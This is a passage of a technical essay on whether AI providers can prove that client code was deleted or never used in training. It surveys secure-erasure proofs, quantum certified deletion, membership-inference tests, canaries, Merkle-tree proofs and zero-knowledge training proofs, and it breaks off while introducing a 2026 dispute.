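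Garg and colleagues assume that the data collector is honest. A well-meaning engineer can use their definition to check whether a deletion system is correctly designed, but it gives the client no way to find out whether the company is honest.

### Why nobody can prove that ordinary data is gone

No procedure can distinguish a provider that has deleted a file from one that first copied it to a disk the procedure does not reach. After making the copy, the dishonest provider can delete the original and answer every question exactly as an honest one would. The client receives the same messages from both, so it has to accept both claims or reject both, whatever it asks.

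Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare the problem to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened proves that they can no longer get at its contents. Returning an encrypted file doesn't prove this, because they could have kept a copy and could read it if the key came out.

The argument relies on two facts: a digital copy is perfect and leaves no mark on the original, and the provider has somewhere to store it. Researchers have found ways to prove deletion, but only where one of these facts does not hold.

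### Proving that a small device is empty

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes how cheap devices, such as wireless sensors, can prove they have erased their memory. If a device has exactly n bits of writable memory, the verifier sends n random bits and asks for them back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room left for anything it stored before.

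Sending the data back is slow, so the device can return a short checksum instead. An ordinary checksum would be unsafe, because the device could calculate it as the data arrived, without storing it. Perito and Tsudik therefore use a checksum that needs a secret key, which is the last random bits to arrive. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds.

The proof assumes that the verifier knows the size of the memory, that nobody has altered the hardware, that a small part of the memory is read-only, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) weakens the last assumption by timing the replies, so that help from a distant accomplice would arrive too late. Protocols of this type can guarantee less, however. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure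 Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025), which compares seven protocols on three small devices, gives an example in which one guarantees the erasure of only 90 percent of 8 kilobytes, and the remaining 800 bytes could hold a database password.

None of this carries over to an AI provider. The client does not know how much storage the provider has, and one unlisted disk defeats the proof. Even if the client knew, and the provider agreed to wipe everything else it held, filling one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) at 100 gigabits per second would take about two and a half years. The proof also shows only that the device is empty at the time of the test. That is enough for removing a virus, which was Perito and Tsudik's purpose, but a client worries that the code was copied off the machine before the test began.

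### Quantum data and the order of the key

Broadbent and Islam prevent copying by using qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Quantum states cannot in general be copied, and measuring them can destroy information. In their scheme, the sender prepares each qubit in one of two ways. Measuring a qubit in the matching way gives its value, while measuring it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the value.

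The sender scrambles the message with the values of the qubits prepared in the first way and uses the others as checks. The recipient doesn't know which are which. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the second way and reports the results. This destroys the values that would unscramble the message, and the sender confirms the deletion by comparing the reported check values with its own. A recipient who measured everything in the first way, to keep the message recoverable, would get each check value right only half the time. With 40 checks, the chance of passing would be about one in a trillion.

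The recipient must not receive the key until it has proved deletion. With the key, it could read the message without disturbing the qubits and then produce a valid proof. The scheme therefore can't be used for an ordinary AI security audit, because the model has to read the code before it is deleted, and what it reads is ordinary data that anyone can copy. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) describes the same weakness in a later scheme, where a dishonest recipient can take the secret and still issue a valid certificate. The paper offers a partial remedy and shows that a perfect one is impossible.

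*Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) adds deletion proofs to many kinds of encryption, and *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) includes certificates that anyone can check. Other researchers have combined deletion proofs with encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it. In principle, a provider could then audit code without seeing it in readable form, but this would require running a frontier model on encrypted quantum data, which no existing machine can do.

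### A ladder of evidence

A client cannot get a complete proof for ordinary data, so it has to judge how much it is taking on trust. The table ranks the available evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the client still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical guarantee | Any provider that follows this procedure meets the definition | The provider followed it |
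| Cryptographic proof | A stated computation ran correctly on a fixed set of data | The data set is the real one, and nobody kept a copy elsewhere |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran on a particular machine, according to a signed statement from the hardware | The chip's maker, the program's design, and every machine outside the statement |
| Statistical test | A model or provider behaves as it would if the data were gone | The test would have noticed a remaining trace |
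| Auditor's opinion | The records and systems that the auditor saw matched the promise | The auditor's skill and independence, and the provider's openness |
| Bare promise | Who is liable if the promise proves false | The provider |

Evidence of different strengths often has to be combined, and the combination is only as strong as its weakest part. If a provider publishes a flawless removal procedure but offers no evidence of having run it, the client has only the provider's word. A cryptographic proof could close that gap. *zkUnlearner* (2025) offers zero-knowledge proofs of removal, which show that a computation was correct without revealing the data and are designed to resist forging. Thudi and colleagues warn that proving a computation is not quite enough, because a model's owner could use the real training run to find substitute records and then correctly run the computation on those.

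Cryptographic proofs can also fail because of what they assume. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes for certifying properties of models. Most either did not state when the company learns which data the check will use, or assumed that the company had produced its model or training data honestly. A company that knows which data the check will use before it commits to its training data can invent training data that passes.

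Statistical tests are the strongest evidence that a client can sometimes gather without the provider's help, but as with canaries, finding a trace proves much more than finding none. Tests on weights have a similar weakness. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that the usual measures of removal give the data's owner no verifiable evidence of deletion, and none of the eleven methods it compared did well on both those measures and auditability. Its proposed audit compares the model before and after removal, so the client would need the provider to supply both versions and would have to trust that they were the right ones.

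## Can a client detect its code in a model?

Suppose the provider trained a new model on the payments company's transcripts and then deleted them, leaving a trace only in the weights. The company can't inspect the weights, but it can send text to the new model and look for signs that the training data included its code.

### How training leaves a trace

A training update lowers the loss on the text it uses. For a language model, the loss is an average over the tokens of the text:

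L(x, θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, θ)

Here x is a file of n tokens, and the sum runs over the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it.

Most of the improvement comes from general skill, since a model trained on thousands of payment systems will predict the next line of another one quite well. Memorisation is the extra probability that comes from training on one particular text. Given the code around the payments company's 7,350-dollar refund limit, a model that never trained on it might give that number a probability of one in 10,000. A model that gives it one in ten has probably memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high probability shows memorisation only if it exceeds what the model gives to comparable text from outside its training data.

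Membership inference is a statistical test for this extra probability. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced it for models that classify data, including some built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. For a code file and a language model, it works like this:

1. Compute the loss on the file. A low loss may mean that the model trained on the file, or only that the file is easy to predict.
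2. Compute the loss on the same file under a reference model, which is a similar model that did not train on it. Subtract the provider's loss from the reference loss to get a score. The ideal reference is the exactly retrained model.
3. Choose a threshold, and flag the file as training data if its score is higher.
4. Run the test on files whose status is known. The detection rate is the share of training files that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other files that it flags.

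If the file's loss is 0.52 under the provider's model and 0.55 under the reference, the score is 0.03. If 1 percent of files outside the training data score above 0.03, a threshold of 0.03 has a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Researchers plot the two rates against each other at every threshold to get the ROC curve, then report the area under it (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random training file scores higher than a random other file, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is a poor guide for a client because it averages over thresholds at which the client would often accuse innocent providers. A client needs to know the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate.

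### One file is hard to detect, even with an ideal reference

Early benchmarks made these tests look much better than they are. Many compared texts written before a model's training cutoff with texts written after it, and reported AUCs around 0.8. But the two groups differ in topic and style, so a simple classifier can separate them without using the model. On data without such differences, *CheckMIABench* (2026) reported AUCs of only 0.505 and 0.504 for two standard tests of a 7-billion-parameter model.

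Those two tests use no reference model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined how much reference models help. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. Each target model had 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the same texts. About half of the reference models had therefore trained on any given text, and the test compared the target's loss on that text with the losses of the reference models that had trained on it and those that had not.

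Under typical conditions, where each model trained once on the amount of text that a standard scaling rule recommends for its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The model with a billion parameters reached only 0.553. Going from 128 to 256 reference models made almost no difference. Training on less text or for more passes raised the AUC. A model with 140 million parameters reached 0.753 when it trained once on about a million texts, a seventh of the recommended number. Ten passes over the recommended number of texts raised the AUC of a model of the same size from 0.573 to 0.797. In another experiment, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores had not been in the training data.

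Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came closer to exact retraining in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and swapped 7,814 documents into the data. Each document had a partner of similar length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two went in. The reference was the original public run, which otherwise had the same data in the same order.

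A single training pass over a document made each of its tokens about 2 percent more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs, so the effect is real, but it is smaller than the ordinary variation between documents. The AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent the test detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. A better statistic raised this to 8.8 percent, and separate thresholds for each type of document raised it to 31.4 percent, largely because of short, formulaic forum posts.

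Repetition makes text much easier to detect. The test detected 41 percent of the papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted four times and 79 percent of those they inserted eight times, though each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. This matters for security audits because the average line of the payments company's code entered four different sessions, and the software resent it with each new request. A provider that trained on raw request logs would therefore train on many copies of the same files. A competent provider would remove duplicates first, which might leave a single copy.

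The trace also weakens over time. Documents seen early in the training stage had lost about four-fifths of their peak effect by its end. The later training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant weakened the trace much less, leaving 89 percent of the average effect.

### A whole codebase is easier, on two conditions

The payments company can pool its thousands of files. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs of documents would give an 80 percent chance of detecting training at a 5 percent false-positive rate. This is the most encouraging result for a client, but it depends on two things that a client normally lacks.

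One is a reference model similar to the target. When Banaei and colleagues used an older version of the target as the reference, the number of pairs rose from 13 to 87. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) points out that imitating a large commercial model is too expensive, so a client would have to use a much less similar one.

The test also needs a fair comparison group. Training a model on many scientific papers also led it to assign higher probability to other papers, including ones it had never trained on, and this side effect was larger than the effect of training on a given paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers the model had never trained on with forum posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9 percent of trials that the model had trained on the papers. If a provider trained a model on a lot of public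 payment software, the model would likewise assign higher probability to the payments company's files, even if it had never trained on them, and testing more files would only strengthen the false result.

### What makes code difficult

Much of a codebase is boilerplate, such as import statements, error handling and test set-up, which a model predicts well whether or not it trained on that file. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect training files in five programming languages. The organisers removed the easy cases by keeping only files that a word-counting classifier had misclassified. Methods based on the model's output probabilities reached AUCs of 0.56 to 0.61.

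The winning method reached 0.773 on one model and 0.753 on another that its designers could not practise on. It gives less weight to boilerplate and more to comments, long names and other marks of individual programmers, which seems sensible. But it also uses the model's internal activations, which a client of Anthropic or OpenAI can't access.

Detection isn't reliable in larger models either, at least in the range researchers have tested. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 methods on open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best method had an average AUC of 0.68, and performance didn't improve noticeably beyond 13 billion parameters. Across methods, the average AUC was 0.56 for Python files and 0.59 for Java files. Frontier models may behave differently, but nobody outside the companies that build them has the data to check.

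Most repositories also contain copies of open-source libraries, which the provider may have trained on legitimately. The client has to remove these files before testing, along with its own modified versions of them. A private fork of a public library is a close neighbour of the public code, and Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag close neighbours of training examples as if they were the examples themselves.

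The client's code would also be a tiny part of the training data. OLMo 2 1B, which is small by current standards, trained on 4 trillion tokens before the stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated. The payments company's 5 million tokens would be about 1/800,000 of that.

Finally, the test needs the model's probability for every token in a file that the client supplies, which an interface may not return. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026), which tests whether models have trained on coding benchmarks, describes access to token probabilities as realistic for many commercial services. But some interfaces return only text, and probabilities for the tokens a model generates are not enough, so a client should check what it would get.

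### Why a high score is not proof

Suppose the payments company gets over all these obstacles, and its files score suspiciously high. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that it still could not prove its case to a judge. The company would have to show that a score this high is unlikely from a model that did not train on its code. That probability is the false-positive rate:

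Pr[the test flags x | the model trained on D without x]

The probability is taken over all the models that training without x could produce. The company would have to train several such models to estimate it, but it has neither the provider's data nor the money.

The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model cannot have trained on, such as texts written after its training data ended. Zhang and colleagues object that newer texts differ from older ones, and that tests on even perfectly similar texts would not reveal whether the model happens to predict this particular file unusually well.

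A more careful substitute compares a published text with unpublished alternatives, such as earlier drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because the internet is full of reviews and fan pages that mention him.

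Cooper and colleagues are more optimistic. Their test scores the suspect text alongside N control texts that are known to be absent from the training data, and calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 controls scores as high as the suspect file, p is 0.01. The guarantee holds if a suspect file that was not in the training data would be like another draw from the controls. Cooper and colleagues therefore get their error rate from the choice of texts, while Zhang and colleagues first define it over the training of models. In practice, they disagree about whether good enough controls exist. Cooper and colleagues took their Wikipedia controls from after the model's training cutoff, which introduces the time shift that worries Zhang and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching can only be a best effort.

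The payments company is in a better position than a novelist to detect its text in a model. Hardly anyone discusses its private code online, so the Harry Potter problem mostly disappears. The company can also use files it never sent to the provider as controls. If it withheld those files for a reason, such as their sensitivity, they would differ from the rest. Choosing them at random before the audit avoids this.

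### Planting a canary

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof, of which a canary is the most useful for a client. The fake keys described earlier reveal a leak only when somebody uses them, but a client can look for a training canary directly in the model's probabilities.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a small training set, with the nine digits picked at random from a billion possibilities. After training, they compared the probability the model gave this sentence with the probability it gave the same sentence with each of the other numbers. The planted number had the highest probability, and most of the next most likely numbers differed from it by only a digit or two.

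They measure the result as exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With a billion candidates, a canary that ranks first has an exposure of log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. A canary that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of about 20 bits. If the model never trained on the canary, every rank is equally likely, so the exposure is 1 bit or less half the time.

This solves the problem of the false-positive rate. Since the client chose the number at random and the model could not depend on the choice, the probability that the number ranks among the top k of |X| candidates by luck is at most k/|X|. For first place among a billion candidates, that is one in a billion, and the client can calculate this without training a model. The client doesn't need to score all the candidates either. If the canary beats 999 randomly chosen alternatives, the probability that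 it did so by luck is one in 1,000.

The payments company could add a line to a settlement module that sets a batch reference to a random nine-digit number. The number must appear nowhere else, and each provider or reseller should get a different one. Otherwise a positive result would show only that the code had reached a training set somehow, perhaps through a contractor who put it on a public website.

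Canaries can also be missing from the model for reasons that have nothing to do with an honest provider:

- Filters that remove passwords and keys from training data may remove a random string too, while leaving the code around it.
- Developers often train a model only on its own replies in a transcript and skip the files it read. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses planted codes to study how this masking affects memorisation. The canary would be in a masked file, while the findings about the client's flaws would be in the replies.
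- If the provider trained on summaries or synthetic exercises made from the code, the canary would almost certainly be absent. Derived data escapes this test almost completely.
- One appearance may be too few. When Carlini and colleagues tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, a canary that made up about one in a billion training sequences had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 insertions the exposure was only 10 bits. Much smaller models memorised canaries after a handful of insertions.

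A client could combine random selection with the pooling that worked for Banaei and colleagues. It would write, say, 100 pairs of realistic but useless modules, flip a coin for each pair, and put only the chosen module in the repository it sends. If the provider never trained on the code, the chosen modules would have no systematic advantage over their partners, whatever reference model the client used. A poor reference model would weaken the test but not bias it. The test still requires an interface that returns probabilities and a client willing to add useless code to its repository.

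Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks as proof. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and writes text that slightly favours one of them, and a model trained on enough of that text favours the same list. They cite work that detected watermarks when as little as 5 percent of the training text carried one. The payments company's share of a frontier training run would be thousands of times smaller, so a watermark would help only if the provider had trained a specialised model on a small set of audits.

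### Getting the code back out

The most persuasive evidence would be the model reproducing the code. If a short prompt made it write out 50 consecutive tokens of the payments company's fraud-detection rules, few people would think it was a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of proof when the passage is long and unpredictable and does not appear in the prompt. This test also works through an interface that returns only text.

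*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting varying amounts of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, all from 2025, despite their safeguards. Popular books are a favourable case for extraction, though, because copies and quotations of them are spread across the internet, while a private repository might enter the training data only once.

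A short match between a model's output and a client's code is weak evidence that the model was trained on that code. Cooper and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter open model the start of Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some written later. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5 percent of the training passages, but the test's false-positive rate was 1.8 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent successes could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, there were almost no false positives. Short matches are probably even less reliable in code, where a 10-token line may be the only sensible way to write something.

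Failure to extract a text proves even less about whether the model was trained on it. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. They found almost no memorisation of another novel, *Killer Instinct*, although it was in the training data too. Hayes and colleagues found no link between membership scores and extraction. Of their 1,000 highest-scoring texts, 713 were training texts, and the easiest of these to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

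A client that finds its code in a model's output should first check that the code didn't come from the context. A model can reproduce private code it was never trained on if the account has a connected repository or a saved memory file, so the test needs a fresh account with neither.

### Asking the model is not a test

A client cannot reliably find out whether a model trained on its code by asking the model. The model generates its reply through ordinary inference, without looking up a list of training documents. A denial may only reflect how the provider trained the model to answer such questions. The weights may still contain a trace of the code, since models often cannot reproduce texts they trained on.

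A model's statement that it has seen the code is no better as evidence. If a question mentions the 7,350-dollar refund limit, the model can repeat that detail and seem to remember it. When Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat passages they gave it, it copied training passages and unfamiliar ones at the same rate. Shi and colleagues tested two methods that prompt the model instead of measuring the probability of the text, and both had an average AUC of 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

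### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the payments company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the provider trained on its code. It runs a test that detects such training 20 percent of the time and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and the result is negative. The probability that the provider trained on the code is now

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.0400 / 0.9805 ≈ 4.1 percent

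The negative result lowered the company's estimated probability that its code is in the model from 5 percent to 4.1 percent, which hardly justifies the effort. A positive result would have raised it to 51 percent.

The table applies the same calculation to other tests, always starting from 5 percent. Its first and third rows use detection rates from Banaei and colleagues, whose reference model was better than any client could get. The 20 percent in the other two rows is an assumption.

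| Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Probability after a negative | Probability after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, in the training data once | 3.8% | 1% | 4.9% | 17% |
| The payments company's test | 20% | 1% | 4.1% | 51% |
| One document, in the training data eight times | 79% | 1% | 1.1% | 81% |
| Canary that must rank first among a billion | 20% | One in a billion | 4.0% | Over 99.9999% |

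The canary's tiny false-positive rate makes a positive result overwhelming evidence. Any remaining doubt would be about the client's own procedure, such as whether the number was really random and stayed private. The low false-positive rate barely strengthens a negative result, because the value of a negative depends almost entirely on the detection rate.

Repeating the test has limited value because canaries in the same repository are not independent. Ten independent negatives at a 20 percent detection rate would bring the probability down to about 0.6 percent, but if a filter removed one of ten canaries in a repository, it probably removed them all.

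Planting the same canary in many files might raise the detection rate, because exposure tends to grow with repetition, unless the provider removes repeated lines. The client can't know how much this would help, because it can't see how the provider filters its data or how often a canary survives a frontier training run. The provider could measure this by planting canaries in its own training data, as Google did with Smart Compose.

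## Can a company prove that the code was never used in training?

A cooperative provider might be able to prove that the payments company's code never entered training, because it has the weights, the training data and the records of every run. The client has none of these and cannot prove it from outside.

If a provider finished training a model before receiving the code, that model cannot contain any trace of the code, however careless or dishonest the provider was later. The model that performs a security audit is normally in this position, so the provider only has to prove when its training ended. It is harder to prove that later models weren't trained on the code, and providers now release new models every few months.

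### Controls on what reaches a training run

Access rules are the weakest control. The provider keeps client transcripts in a separate store, and the accounts that run training programs have no permission to read it. This prevents accidents, such as an engineer pointing a training job at a whole directory of logs. But an administrator can grant the permission, copy the files and then revoke the permission. An outsider who inspects the settings sees only what they are that day.

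A data-lineage record lists, for each dataset, the data that went into it. Suppose one program summarises the payments company's transcripts, another filters the summaries, and a training run reads the result. If every program records its inputs, a search that starts from the transcripts will lead to the training run. Lineage can therefore catch derived data even after the wording has changed. It fails when a person carries the information. If an engineer reads a finding and writes a similar exercise from memory, the new dataset has no recorded source.

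A signed manifest prevents a provider from secretly changing its record of a training run. The manifest lists the hashes of the starting weights, the training program, every data file and the finished weights. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes, that a program computes from a file. Changing one byte of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Publishing a hash is therefore a simple cryptographic commitment, which fixes the file's contents without revealing them. The provider signs the manifest and deposits it with an outside time-stamping service.

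Developers often continue training an existing model, so the manifests have to cover every earlier model, back to the randomly initialized weights. Otherwise, the code could have entered through one of those models. A signature shows only who issued the manifest, so a manifest that omits a data file looks the same as a complete one.

If a provider publishes the hash of a model's weights on 1 March, anyone who later gets access to the weights can recompute the hash and confirm that they haven't changed since. A client who uses the model only through an interface can't do this, so they can't tell whether its answers come from those weights or from a version trained later.

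A proof of inference addresses this gap by showing that a particular output came from committed weights. A system called zkLLM, which proves the whole computation, took 388 seconds to prove one inference on Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The client checks them in 12 milliseconds. However, the proof is larger, about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and a single check may miss a discrepancy outside that path.

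The payments audit has 8,000 requests, in 200 sessions of 40. Proving them all at 388 seconds each would take 36 days of computing, even for a model that is tiny by frontier standards. With the faster method, the provider could commit to all 8,000 computations and the client could then pick 80 at random to check. If the provider had used a different model for 5 percent of the requests, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98 percent.

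### Proving that a file is not on the list

Suppose the provider's manifest covers 2⁴⁰ training documents, about 1.1 trillion. It can prove that a given file is not among them without showing the client any of the others. The method uses a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into a single hash:

1. The provider hashes every document and sorts the hashes in numerical order.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results. After 40 rounds one hash remains, called the root, and the provider publishes it.
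3. The client hashes its own file and sends only the hash.
4. The provider finds the two neighbours in the sorted list between which the client's hash would fall. It sends both, each with a path, which is the 40 other hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry.
5. The client recomputes the root from both entries and checks that their positions are adjacent. If they are, nothing lies between them, and the file is not on the list.

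The two paths contain at most 80 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 2,560 bytes in total. They usually contain fewer distinct hashes, because neighbours share the upper part of their paths. If the payments company has 5,000 files, proofs for all of them take up less than 13 megabytes. The provider has to store about 70 terabytes for the whole tree, which is little for a company that holds a trillion documents.

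The client also has to know that the provider sorted the list. In an unsorted tree, a dishonest provider could show two adjacent entries, one below and one above the client's hash in value, even though the hash was elsewhere in the tree. Somebody has to check the order of the whole list, or the provider has to prove that it is sorted.

Even a correctly sorted tree proves very little, because it detects only exact copies. Changing one byte gives a different hash, and even an honest provider changes much more when it strips comments, splits long files or stores a file inside a longer transcript. A better tree would hold a hash of every run of 50 consecutive tokens. For a corpus of about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) tokens, the tree would take up about 9 petabytes, but the proof for one passage would grow only to 3,008 bytes. The client would ask only about distinctive passages, because its boilerplate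 would match public code. A program that renamed one variable in each passage would still defeat the check.

Neither tree can detect data derived from the code. For example, a note that the refund service trusts an unchecked field shares no run of 50 tokens with the source code, so the proof of absence would be valid even if the client's secret were in the training set.

The provider also decides what goes on the list. If it leaves out a folder of transcripts, every proof still succeeds, because nothing connects the root to the weights.

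### Connecting the list to the weights

Jia and colleagues proposed such a connection in 2021, called proof-of-learning, to let developers show that they had trained a model themselves rather than stolen it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies the idea to a question much closer to the client's. It describes a trust that supplies training data to developers and wants to verify that they used no other data.

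During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, at intervals. With each one it saves a list of the data used since the last checkpoint and details such as the state of the training program. A verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next and accepts any difference from the saved weights within a set tolerance, as with the step-by-step logs that Thudi and colleagues examined.

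Repeating every interval would mean repeating the whole training run, so verifiers are likely to check a sample. A sample may be enough to show that somebody did the work of training, but it is a poor way to rule out one client's code. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 20. If the provider used the payments company's code in a single interval, the verifier has a 2 percent chance of checking it. If the provider spread the code over 100 intervals, the verifier has about an 88 percent chance of checking at least one of them, but each holds only a hundredth of the code, and its effect may fall within the tolerance.

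The tolerance also made spoofing possible. Attackers showed that they could take finished weights, invent a series of checkpoints leading up to them, and slightly alter the training examples until each invented step passed the check. This takes less computation than honest training. The forgery that Thudi and colleagues described is more worrying for a client, because it hides the use of particular records in training.

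Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, respond with two further checks. They call any protocol of this type a proof of training data. The trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which software generates the random choices in training. If the seed determines the order of the data, the trainer has less room to search for a convenient order afterwards.

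The other check relies on a model briefly overfitting to data it has just trained on. If the log lists a batch that the trainer did not use, the next checkpoint should lack the usual temporary improvement on that batch. This can expose a forged log, because substitute records may push the weights in the right direction and still show no sign that the model trained on them. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught every known attack in the proof-of-learning literature.

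The margin is much smaller for a single client's code, because one training pass over a document leaves a faint trace. A verifier with the checkpoints could test for the trace soon after each interval, before it fades, but would probably still miss one replaced file. Hundreds of replaced files would be easier to detect.

All of this requires the provider to expose its data and weights to a verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on checking compliance with rules on large training runs, describes a way to avoid that. The verifier holds only hashes of the checkpoints and data. The provider loads the files into a neutral computing cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage, and the cluster reruns the chosen intervals of training and reports whether the results match. Both sides have to trust the cluster, and the rerun has to reproduce the original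 closely, which is technically difficult.

Even a complete proof that one training run excluded the code would not rule out its use in another. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per weight per token. One pass over the payments company's 5 million tokens with a trillion-weight model would therefore take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about eight hours on one chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. An inspector who counted only the provider's large training runs would miss it. To prove that no run used the code, the provider would have to account for nearly all of its computing.

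### Proving a training run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need for a neutral cluster. The provider commits to its data and its weights, then produces a proof that running a stated training algorithm on this data gives these weights. The verifier learns only that this statement is true, and does not have to repeat any training. Because the proof covers the exact arithmetic, it also removes the tolerance that spoofers exploited.

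*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider first proves the training run. Outsiders can then ask it to compute any function of the committed data and prove the answer. The payments company could ask whether any training document closely resembles its fraud-detection rules. A Merkle tree cannot show this. The audit would not cover data left out of the commitment, but the training proof shows that the run used no such data.

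The obstacle is the amount of computation, because a proof of training has to cover every forward pass, gradient and update. A system from 2023 handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model with a single layer of weights. Kaizen, from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and VGG-11 is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

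*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by freezing the language model and training only a small set of additional weights. Proving one step took 16.8 seconds for the smaller of its two configurations and 31.2 seconds for the larger. A run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours with the smaller configuration, and the final proof is 4.1 megabytes and takes a fifth of a second to check. This is nearly practical, and it applies to one plausible misuse, in which a provider adapts a model to security work by training it on past audits. But the proof does not cover how the frozen model was trained.

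*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids proving the training run. The provider commits to its finished weights, a verifier then chooses some text, and the provider proves what loss the weights give on it. Because the provider commits to the weights first, it can't adjust the model to the chosen text. The estimated proving time for a model with 13 billion weights is 131 seconds, which is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations, not the time of one complete run.

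| System | What it proves | Demonstrated on | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | The trainer carried out each training step correctly | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| Differentially private training (2024) | The trainer added the promised noise | CIFAR-10, a small set of images | About 100 hours in total |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Additional weights came from declared data | Small additions to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
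| Liang and colleagues | Fixed weights give a stated loss on chosen text | Language models of up to 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the largest |

The method from Liang and colleagues handles by far the largest models, but it does not show which data produced the weights. It would still help the payments company, which needs the loss on its own files to run a membership test but may be using an interface that returns only text. Liang and colleagues list this use. If the company had planted 100 pairs of modules as canaries and sent the provider one of each pair, the provider would have to prove 200 losses, which would take about seven hours at 131 seconds each. The result would be as trustworthy as the canaries, and the provider could not have answered from a cleaner model than the one it committed to.

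This requires the provider to disclose the model's architecture, which frontier companies usually keep secret. The client also has to hand over the text it wants to test, including the modules it held back. That does not harm the test, because the weights are already fixed, but the client could not use the same modules in a later test.

### A disputed discovery

A dispute in 2026 shows how hard it is to answer such a suspicion without this evidence. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that about 950 AI agents, searching for 21 hours, had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a partner gene and a long series of repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the gene-editing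 tool, but nobody knows what they do.

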